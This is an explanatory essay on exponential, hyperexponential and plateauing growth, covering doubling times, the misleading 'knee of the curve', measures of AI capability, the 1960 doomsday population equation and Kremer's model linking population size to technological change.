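# Does technological progress keep speeding up? Exponential growth, hyperexponential growth and plateaus

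## How do exponential growth, hyperexponential growth and a plateau differ?

Technological progress is the long-term rise in what people can make and do. Economists, historians and engineers track it using many measures, such as output per worker, the number of transistors on a chip or, lately, the difficulty of the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) can carry out. They disagree about whether its percentage growth rate changes over time. Some think the rate stays steady. Others think it rises because each advance helps produce the next, and many economists think it falls because each advance takes more effort than the one before.

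Exponential growth, hyperexponential growth and a plateau differ in how long each successive doubling of a measure of progress takes. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time as the last. In hyperexponential growth, each takes less time, and as growth nears a plateau, each takes more. Anyone with a long enough record can check which pattern it fits, but the difference is hard to see on an ordinary graph, where all three can look like a line that starts low and ends high.

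### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

A growth rate is the increase over a short period divided by the quantity's present size. At 3% a year, 100 gains 3 and 1,000 gains 30. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and the quantity always takes the same time to double. That time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the rate. For small rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double, while an economy that grows at 3% takes about 23. If computers double in speed and capacity every 18 months, as one version of Moore's law has it, they improve by about 60% a year. Over fifty years, that amounts to 33 doublings, or nearly a ten-billion-fold increase. Felten argues that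 exponential growth is ordinary and that only the rate was unusual for computers.

On a logarithmic plot, the slope of the line shows the growth rate. Equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, whether it is fast or slow. If the growth rate rises, the line bends upward; this is hyperexponential growth, which many authors call superexponential. If the rate falls, the line bends downward, and if growth stops, the line becomes flat. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plotted population estimates from the year 0 onward this way and found that the line bends strongly upward.

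The gap ratio gives the same information in one number. It is the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Progress is speeding up if the ratio is below 1 and slowing if it is above 1. The ratio also works for the gaps between milestones, even if there is no quantity that doubles.

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) objects to using doubling times for anything but exponential growth, and compares it to describing the cuttlefish, which changes color, as a green animal. The doubling time of any other curve changes, so a forecast from a single value goes wrong. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from one doubling time, but it doesn't apply to the gap ratio, which measures how the doubling time changes.

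### One equation, three cases

A single equation covers a steady rate, a rising one and a falling one:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the quantity, t is time, dx/dt is the speed at which x increases, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b. This rate is constant if b = 0, rises as x increases if b is positive, and falls as x increases if b is negative.

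Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this equation to a 1960 article on world population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, and retells their reason for letting b differ from zero. Two separate populations that each grow at 1% also grow at 1% when counted together, so exponential growth needs no contact between the parts. People do interact, though. They copy one another's inventions, which favours a larger group, and they compete for land, which holds it back. Either way the scale of the whole comes to matter. For any b other than zero the solution, with x₀ as the starting value, is

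x = (x₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

**When b is above 0**, x takes (1 − 2^(−b)) / (a·b·x^b) to double from its present value. The next doubling starts from 2x, which makes the denominator 2^b times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last, so the gap ratio is constant and below 1. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. In the formula, x becomes infinite at t = 1/(a·b·x₀^b). Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity and the growth that leads to it hyperbolic.

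Suppose b = 1 and x starts at 1, growing at first by 2.5% a year, so a = 1/40. The first doubling takes 20 years. By then the growth rate has reached 5% a year, so the next doubling takes 10 years, the one after that 5, then 2.5, and so on. All these doubling times add up to 40 years. After 39 years x is 40, and about five weeks before the end of year 40 it reaches 400.

Even if size has a much weaker effect on growth, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, only later. Johansen and Sornette stress that any positive power is enough. At b = 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, which would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth in a short record. But if the first doubling takes 20 years, the formula still reaches infinity after about 299 years.

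No real quantity becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette interpret a singularity as a sign that a change of regime is coming. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to lower growth rates in any finite system long before a singularity. The date in a hyperbolic formula is best read as the latest point by which the formula must stop describing the world.

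When **b is below 0**, the gap ratio is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last, but x still grows without limit. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) worked through this case in *When economic growth is less than exponential* because they thought economists had neglected it. They complained that their colleagues tended to see only a choice between exponential growth and stagnation. One had written that without constant growth the economy "grinds to a halt". At b = −1, x gains the same amount every year, so the doublings take 20, 40, 80 and 160 years, and so on. At b = −2, even the yearly gain shrinks, and each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

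American productivity may be a real case of additive growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) examined total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. With its 1947 level set at 100, it has since gained about 2.5 points a year. That was 2.5% growth at the start, but only 1.25% forty years later, when the level had doubled. On this reading, the next doubling takes 80 years, and the productivity slowdown occurs because the same yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising level. The additive model predicted better than the exponential one in most of a panel of 23 countries, and the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger.

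The yearly gain in the United States was much smaller before the 1930s, so a straight line does not fit the whole record either. A straight line and an exponential also diverge slowly. With 2% growth and 1% noise in the data, it takes about ten years, by one estimate, to distinguish them clearly.

### Shorter doublings without a singularity

Doubling times can keep getting shorter without the quantity ever reaching a singularity, the point where it becomes infinite in a finite time, although in this equation the two always go together.

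If x = exp(c·t²), or e raised to the power c·t², with c a positive constant, the growth rate is 2·c·t, which rises by the same amount every year. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) calls this a second-order exponential and notes that it accelerates indefinitely. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next four take 8.3, 6.4, 5.4 and 4.7 years. The first n doublings take 20·√n years in total, so the hundredth ends in year 200, and it lasts about a year. Because √n has no upper limit, x is finite at every date.

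Other curves also speed up forever without reaching a singularity. Harper uses one with t^1.5 in the exponent, and Roodman points to double exponentials, in which the logarithm of x grows exponentially.

The two curves differ in how the gap ratio changes. For the hyperbola it stays constant at a value below 1. For exp(c·t²) it starts at 0.41 and rises towards 1, through 0.77, 0.84 and 0.88. After only two doublings, exp(c·t²) would have looked more explosive, because its second doubling took 8.3 years against the hyperbola's 10. A few shrinking gaps are therefore good evidence of acceleration but poor evidence of a singularity. A ratio that stays below some fixed number under 1 guarantees that the gaps add up to a finite total, but if the ratio rises towards 1, the total may be finite or infinite.

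*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve AI, argues that superexponential growth without a singularity is the default. It distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but half the generation time. Suppose each round takes a year, and successive rounds multiply a quantity by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. If this pattern continues, the doubling time falls towards zero, but each year still contains a finite number of doublings, so there is no singularity. Hyperbolic growth, which does reach a singularity, requires the rounds themselves to get shorter, and quickly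 enough.

### The logistic curve, and what counts as a plateau

A plateau needs a ceiling, or something close to one, and none of the curves so far has one. The standard equation that does is the logistic:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate x would have without one. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket and the growth both approach zero. The result is an S-curve, and the yearly gain peaks at its inflection point, where x is half of K.

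The percentage growth rate falls from the start, though at first by amounts too small to notice. If x starts at 1% of the ceiling, and r is set so that x would double every 20 years without a ceiling, the first six doublings take 20.3, 20.6, 21.2, 22.6, 26.1 and 38.4 years. x is then at 64% of the ceiling, so it cannot double again.

| Growth | Successive doublings, in years | On a logarithmic plot |
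|---|---|---|
| Exponential (b = 0) | 20, 20, 20, 20 … | Straight line |
| Hyperbolic (b = 1) | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 … | Bends up towards a vertical wall at year 40 |
| exp(c·t²) | 20, 8.3, 6.4, 5.4 … | Bends up, with no wall |
| Constant yearly gain (b = −1) | 20, 40, 80, 160 … | Bends down, never levels off |
| Logistic, from 1% of the ceiling | 20.3, 20.6, 21.2, 22.6, 26.1, 38.4, never | Nearly straight, then flat |

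Longer gaps between doublings show that the percentage growth rate has fallen, but people often treat them as proof that progress is reaching a plateau, or treat evidence of a plateau as proof that the gaps are lengthening. With a constant yearly gain, the gaps at first lengthen much faster than on the logistic curve, yet growth has no ceiling, while the logistic curve does. An argument for a plateau also needs a physical or economic limit that can serve as K, or yearly gains that are shrinking towards zero. Even shrinking gains don't prove there is a plateau, because when b = −2 the gains shrink but growth still has no ceiling.

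Slower growth can still matter. An economy on the b = −1 path adds as much output in its hundredth year as in its first.

### The shape depends on the unit

All of this assumes that x is measured in meaningful units. Some changes of unit don't affect the type of growth. For example, a chip can be described by its lines per millimetre or its transistors per square millimetre, and the number of transistors grows roughly as the square of the number of lines. If the number of lines grows exponentially, so does the number of transistors, with half the doubling time. A hyperbolic curve also stays hyperbolic when squared, and it reaches infinity on the same date.

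The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so a quantity that doubles every year gains a fixed amount every year in logarithmic units. For steel measured in tonnes, using a logarithmic scale only changes how the data is displayed, because everyone agrees on what a tonne is. AI capability has no agreed unit, and two of the most popular ways to measure it are related in such a way that one is roughly the logarithm of the other.

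One measure of AI progress is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task a model should complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. METR also gives a stricter 80% time horizon.

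The other is a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on harder ones.

The ECI has no maximum and no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C. Epoch does intend a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between the two models correspond to about four doublings, or tasks about 16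 times as long. If the index gained a steady 10 points a year, its graph would be a straight line, while the graph of the matching time horizon, which would double every six months, would get steeper and steeper.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". It finds the same relation in METR's data, where a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the test suite it solves. Its explanation is that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with the task's difficulty. If so, equal steps in ability will appear as equal multiples of time, whoever takes the test.

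The essay also gives a reason to doubt that minutes measure capability directly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but few people would say the models themselves improved that much. The essay grants that time may still be what matters, as it does to an employer who pays by the hour, and in that case the exponential is the right description of progress.

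Neither unit is clearly better, and the choice matters less than it may seem for judging whether progress is speeding up. As long as 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a steeper ECI line means that the time horizon is doubling faster. We can therefore look for a speed-up in an index by timing how long it takes to gain a fixed number of points. The weakness of this method is that it assumes ten points mean the same everywhere on the scale. That assumption comes from Epoch's statistical model, and no measurement can confirm it directly. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) raises the same concern about plotting benchmark scores over time and looking for speed-ups and inflection points in them.

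Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective compute used for AI, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. If each equal step in capability instead takes ten times as much compute as the last, capability grows linearly. They think either relationship is possible, as is anything in between.

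### Loose words

Authors define these terms differently. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) reserves "hyperexponential" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, which would exclude exp(c·t²). Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, equates superexponential growth in AI with increasing acceleration, meaning a positive third derivative. That definition is too broad, because it includes ordinary exponential growth and even x = t³, for which each doubling takes about 26% longer than the last. The definition by a rising percentage rate is stricter than Orban's and broader than the 2016 paper's, and a reader can check it against data with just a logarithmic plot.

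"Singularity" is used even more loosely. Felten credits the writer Vernor Vinge with borrowing the word from mathematics to describe a future in which machine intelligence improves too fast for people to follow. Felten doubts that a literal singularity will occur, and adds that even ordinary super-exponential growth does not produce one. That is true of exp(c·t²) but not of hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use the word for any very rapid take-off of AI, even if the mathematics involves no infinity. A forecast of "the Singularity" may therefore assume only steady exponential growth.

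## Why does every point on an exponential curve look like the knee?

An exponential curve has no point where it turns from flat to steep, although people who expect rapid change often say that progress has reached this "knee of the curve". On an ordinary graph the line does look flat and then steep, but the place where it seems to turn depends on where the graph ends. Graphs of progress usually end in the present, so the knee tends to appear in the recent past, no matter what year the graph is drawn.

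### The same picture at every date

Take a quantity that grows as e^t. For any shift of s years,

e^(t+s) = e^s · e^t

In the equation e^(t+s) = e^s · e^t, the left side is the curve s years further on, and the right side is the original curve with every height multiplied by e^s. Moving along the curve therefore only stretches it vertically, and rescaling the vertical axis to fit restores the original picture. A growth rate of k gives the same result, with e^(ks) as the stretching factor. *Exponential self similarity*, a short mathematical note, also shows the converse: a smooth curve that only stretches vertically when shifted must have a slope proportional to its height, which makes it exponential.

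Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and the vertical axis runs from zero to the latest value. The line is at half the chart's height ten years before the right-hand edge, and at a tenth of it 33 years before, because a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings. The line therefore reaches a tenth of the height in 1867 if the chart ends in 1900, and in 1967 if it ends in 2000. On the chart ending in 2000, the whole nineteenth century lies in the bottom thousandth, too low to tell apart from the axis.

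A geometric definition of the knee, such as the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees, also depends on the chart's scale. If a quantity doubles every 10 years, its curve reaches 45 degrees 28 years before the end of a square chart that covers 100 years, and 38 years before the end of one that covers 200. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew one exponential four times, changing only the vertical scale, and its apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

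### Kurzweil's knee

Modis was reviewing *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that technological change was just beginning to reach the knee of the curve. He defined the knee as the stage when an exponential trend "becomes noticeable", and expected explosive growth shortly afterwards. A chart in the chapter marks the knee on a curve of "technology capability", but it gives no unit for capability and no dates on the time axis, which runs from 0 to 10.

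*Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), a blogger's account of a talk Kurzweil gave that autumn, illustrates the idea with two graphs. In the first, people notice the exponential at about point 9 on the horizontal axis. The second shows the same data over a shorter time. The blogger argued that people can doubt that growth is exponential because a short stretch of the curve looks like a straight line. Kurzweil makes the same argument, and it is correct.

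Kurzweil's account of the distant past is harder to reconcile with an exponential. A thousand years ago, he writes, exponential trends were so flat that they looked like no trend at all, so people expected the future to be like the present, and it was. But at a constant percentage rate, what people had then would have doubled as often as it does now, although they had less of it. If they noticed no change, the percentage rate must have been lower, and growth since then has been hyperexponential. Kurzweil does claim this for some technologies, as part of his "law of accelerating returns". That claim needs evidence that doubling times have shrunk, and a knee on a linear chart doesn't show that.

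Some of Kurzweil's shrinking gaps are compatible with steady exponential growth. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the world would make twenty years of progress, at the pace of 2000, in the next fourteen years and another twenty in the seven after that. The gaps halve because he is timing equal amounts of progress, which take less and less time on any exponential curve, even though his rate still takes ten years to double.

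### When a threshold rescues the idea

In a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) repeats that exponentials have no knees but allows that "knee" might mean the moment when growth starts to have a very serious impact on society.

A point on an exponential curve can stand out if something outside the curve sets a threshold. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner goes on holiday. About seven doublings later, they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The threshold is the size of the lake, which doesn't depend on how anyone draws the graph. Human performance can also set a threshold. Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Computing power may have followed the same exponential before and after that match, but the computer went from losing to winning.

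In early 2020, Adam Becker came across a forecast of hundreds of thousands of American COVID-19 cases by the end of March. There were only a handful at the time. He looked for the mistake and couldn't find one. Becker, a critic of Kurzweil, recalls this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of a 2025 book on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future. An epidemic that doubles at a steady pace has no knee either, but it can still reach a point where hospitals run out of beds, because the number of beds is fixed.

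When a quantity grows exponentially toward a fixed threshold, the number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present level. If the true threshold is ten times higher than assumed, the crossing comes only 3.3 doublings later, which is 33 years for something that doubles every decade but little more than three years for something that doubles annually.

The defence fails for a threshold such as "noticeable", which shifts with the observer because people notice change against what they are used to. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Exponential Knee*, a promotional web page, puts the knee for language AI in December 2025, when its practical impact supposedly became undeniable. That is twenty years after Kurzweil saw information technology in general arriving at the knee. Both dates could be right for different thresholds, but then every threshold people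 care about has its own knee. Crossing a threshold also doesn't make the curve steeper in percentage terms, so the doubling after Kasparov's defeat had no reason to take less time than the one before it.

Modis's argument from the knee has a similar weakness. In 2006 he placed a knee on the curves for world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and found that it fell at between 3% and 28% of the eventual ceiling. He argued that a trend that has reached its knee therefore has less than a hundredfold growth left. But he picked each knee by judgement, on curves whose ceilings he had already estimated. For population, he got 28% by dating the explosion to 1950 and 8% by dating it to the seventeenth century. I don't see how anyone could use such a movable point to work out how far away a ceiling is.

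### Bends that stay where they are

A real bend stays at the same date when later data extend the chart. The simplest kind is a change of slope on a logarithmic plot, where the growth rate shifts from, say, 2% to 4% and the doubling time falls from about 35 years to 17.5. One can test for such a change by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data before the suspected date, extending it, and checking whether later points keep moving further from it. It helps to choose the date beforehand, because a search for the best-looking break in a noisy series will usually find one, whether or not the growth rate changed.

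A high R², the usual measure of how closely points follow a fitted line, is weak evidence that no bend exists. Modis complains that Kurzweil printed it on his exponential fits as a sign of quality. The growth rate of the curve exp(c·t²) keeps rising, yet a straight line fitted to its logarithm from time zero onward still has an R² of about 0.94. The gaps between the data and the fitted line are a better test. If the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, growth has sped up.

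For hyperbolic growth, the formula itself supplies a test. Raising x to the power −b turns the solution into

x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t

which is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. When b = 1, this means plotting 1/x against time. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes 20 years and the singularity comes in year 40, 1/x falls from 1 to 0.5 by year 20 and to 0.25 by year 30. An exponential on the same plot flattens out and never gets to zero. If b is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it along with the date, and a short record will often allow many combinations of the two.

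Yearly gains on an S-curve peak at the inflection point, so they reveal it only after they have stayed lower for longer than ordinary noise would explain. Plotting the percentage growth rate against the level gives an earlier warning. An exponential gives a flat line, a logistic curve gives one that falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, and a hyperbolic curve gives one that rises. The first two results follow from equations that a commenter compares in the online discussion *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential*.

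At first, an S-curve is only slightly below its matching exponential. Modis calculates that the exponential is 15% higher when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and 100% higher at the halfway mark. In practice the difference can stay hidden for longer, because analysts choose the exponential that best fits the data. For cumulative American oil production, Modis found that an exponential fitted about as well as a logistic S-curve until 1951, when the total was around 20% of his estimated ceiling.

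A logistic curve can fit the data much better than an exponential without proving that growth has a ceiling. When Modis compared the two curves on American GDP, the logistic had the lower chi-square, a measure of misfit, at 1,112 against 3,250. That is good evidence that the percentage growth rate had fallen, but the rate would also fall if GDP grew by a constant amount each year, with no ceiling. People may also misplace themselves on an S-curve, much as they do with the knee. A commenter on *All exponentials are eventually s curves* says that people tend to draw themselves at the halfway point when they may be at the 1% mark.

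Although the knee's position doesn't show where progress stands, a change in its distance from the chart's edge shows whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Measured back to the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, this distance is the time the latest tenfold rise took. For the exponential that doubles every ten years, it is 33 years on every chart. For the hyperbolic curve with its singularity in year 40, it falls from 36 years on a chart that ends in year 36 to 18 on one that ends in year 38 and 9 on one that ends in year 39. For a logistic curve that starts out doubling every ten years, it grows from 33 years at the beginning to 42 at the inflection point and 65 at nine-tenths of the ceiling.

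### Earlier generations at the turn

Long before Kurzweil, people thought they were living through the steep part of the curve. The American architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London in 1910 that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" and that his listeners' grandchildren would get results that would stagger them. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity".

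The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure it. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840. He checked this against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 for 1835, which he thought close enough. For the eighteenth century he supposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, and before 1400 he found progress "so slight as to be hardly measurable".

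Adams was therefore claiming hyperexponential growth, with the doubling time shrinking from decades to a single decade. His nineteenth-century figure is based on something measurable, but the earlier ones are guesses. He says the exact period matters little once one accepts the acceleration, but the acceleration is the difference between those periods, so he has to establish them first.

According to Becker, such impressions are suspect because people remember recent events in detail and distant ones only as a few landmarks, like the view from a skyscraper. Recent history therefore looks more crowded in any era. This could explain Burnham's impression even if the pace had never changed, but it can't explain a rise in coal power or in a ship's horsepower.

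Some statements about the present are true at every date on an exponential curve. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price wrote in 1963, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, give the same figure for their own time. Both claims are right. If the number of people who enter science doubles every 15 years, and each lives for another 45, the living are always seven-eighths of all scientists who have ever lived. Price understood that this would have held in 1700 as well. He also saw that such growth had to stop, because less than another century of it would, by his account, produce two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog.

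Old quotations can't show that the current generation is wrong to think it is at a turning point. On a hyperexponential path, every generation is right to say that change is faster than it was for its parents, and on an exponential path, every generation is right that the yearly gains are larger. The quotations are also a biased sample, since people who expected little change are less likely to be quoted in a history of acceleration. Adams remembered many such people, writing that fifty years earlier scientists assumed the pace could not last, and that followers of John Stuart Mill waited decades for a stationary economy.

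The quotations do give reason to doubt that people who feel the acceleration can tell what comes next. Adams expected Americans in the year 2000 to control unlimited power. At his pace of one doubling every ten years, the power in use would have grown about a thousandfold over the twentieth century. World energy use grew a great deal, but far less than that.

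## Did human population and output grow faster than exponentially?

In his Princeton CITP post doubting a literal singularity, Ed Felten also wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. He wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. Population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano didn't expect growth rates to rise forever. He thought the open question was whether humanity had already reached the limits of technology or growth could still reach 10% or even 100% a year.

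Christiano was right about the past. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was about 2%. The table below converts Kremer's figures into doubling times, assuming steady growth between estimates. The population for the last date, 8.062 billion in 2023, is a World Bank figure quoted in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

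| World population | Approximate dates | Years to double | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 million | 3840–2830 BC | 1,010 | |
| 16 to 31 million | 2830–1760 BC | 1,070 | 1.1 |
| 31 to 63 million | 1760–840 BC | 920 | 0.9 |
| 63 to 125 million | 840–335 BC | 500 | 0.5 |
| 125 to 250 million | 335 BC–AD 935 | 1,270 | 2.5 |
| 250 to 500 million | 935–1565 | 630 | 0.5 |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 1565–1820 | 250 | 0.4 |
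| 1 to 2 billion | 1820–1930 | 110 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 1930–1974 | 44 | 0.4 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 1974–2022 | 48 | 1.1 |

For about a thousand years, each doubling of the human population took at most half as long as the one before, which is hyperexponential growth by any definition. The acceleration ended with the doubling from 4 to 8 billion, which took slightly longer than the doubling from 2 to 4 billion. The ancient figures are rough, and the doubling times before the tenth century vary irregularly, but no plausible correction would make a doubling time of 1,000 years equal to one of 44 years.

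### The doomsday equation

The best-known attempt to describe this acceleration with a formula is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* starts with a population that has unlimited food and no enemies. Each individual's chances of giving birth and of dying don't depend on how many others there are, so the population grows exponentially. In a real environment, individuals compete, and growth usually slows as numbers rise. Biologists had found that populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes followed a logistic curve fairly well.

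The authors argued that humans might be different because they can communicate. People who can talk to each other form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play that game better, so the authors let the percentage growth rate rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and estimated k from the data. This is the general growth equation from the first section with b = 1/k.

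They found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the singularity. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November, and the authors chose Friday the 13th, which Yakovenko points out was also von Foerster's birthday.

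The curve missed the 24 estimates by only about 7% on average. The paper claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula put a lone first human about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. The paper said that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had kept food supplies up for a hundred generations.

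Von Foerster didn't believe that the population would become infinite. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), he used the equation to argue for population control, such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

The 13th of November 2026 has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula's figures were slightly low at first. It gave 2.8 billion for 1960, when the world had 3.0 billion people, and 5.0 billion for 1990, when it had 5.3 billion. Three decades after publication, the population was therefore still ahead of a forecast that most readers had taken as a joke. For 2020, however, the formula gives about 27 billion, compared with an actual population of about 7.8 billion. Umpleby's bibliography, *Papers on World Population*, includes his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

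By then the growth rate, which peaked in the late 1960s, had already fallen below the formula's prediction. Population grew by a little under 1.9% a year in the 1970s, when the formula predicted slightly more than that, and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when it predicted 2.4%. The population itself fell below the predicted level only around 1995, because it had earlier risen above it. A forecast of a hyperbolic trend can therefore look accurate for twenty years after the feedback behind the trend has weakened, if people check only the level and not the growth rate.

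Population could not have kept following the formula. By 2002 the formula required population growth of 4% a year, about the most that the fastest-growing countries reached in the twentieth century, and by 2020 it required more than 14%, which is beyond what human reproduction allows. Birth rates fell about thirty years before biological limits would have forced growth below the formula's rate.

The 7% error also made the fit look better than it was, because it was calculated from data that historians have since revised. The formula gives a population of 95 million for the year 1. McEvedy and Jones estimated 170 million in their 1978 population atlas, which Kremer relied on.

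### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors had assumed that larger populations do better but said little about how. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism in which technology determines how many people the land can feed, and the number of people determines how quickly technology improves.

Suppose output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population, α is below 1, and the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that people multiply when income is above some level ȳ and die out faster than they reproduce when it is below. Population therefore settles at

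p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, a doubling of technology eventually leads to eight times as many people, who are no better off than their ancestors.

The other link comes from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. If one farmer uses a field, another can't, but any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing, and inventing it costs the same however many do. Kremer gives each person the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is the research output of one person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

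(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

This is the general growth equation with b = 1. More people find more ideas, those ideas make it possible to feed more people, and the number of people and the number of ideas both grow at a rising percentage rate.

The mechanism depends on the population of the whole area that shares ideas, so it doesn't predict that populous countries will be rich. Belgium, for example, can use inventions from everywhere. Critics also object that inventors clustered in a few places and periods, such as ancient Greece and Song China, while large regions invented little. Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most of the variation between countries or over a few decades. His claim requires only that such differences average out over millennia and are unrelated to population size.

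Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and growth was close to zero when the population was close to zero, consistent with the equation. When he estimated the exponent b from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4.

Kremer argues against the alternative explanation that technology speeds up its own growth regardless of population. To reproduce the population record this way, each doubling of technology would have to make it grow about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up anything like that much. I find this argument stronger than his regression, which by itself mostly confirms that growth sped up while population rose.

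Kremer also drew separate evidence from the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions started with similar technology, so if population drives invention, the largest should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technological level as by land area.

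| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On nearby Flinders Island, which is much smaller, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If population made no difference, the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order by technology.

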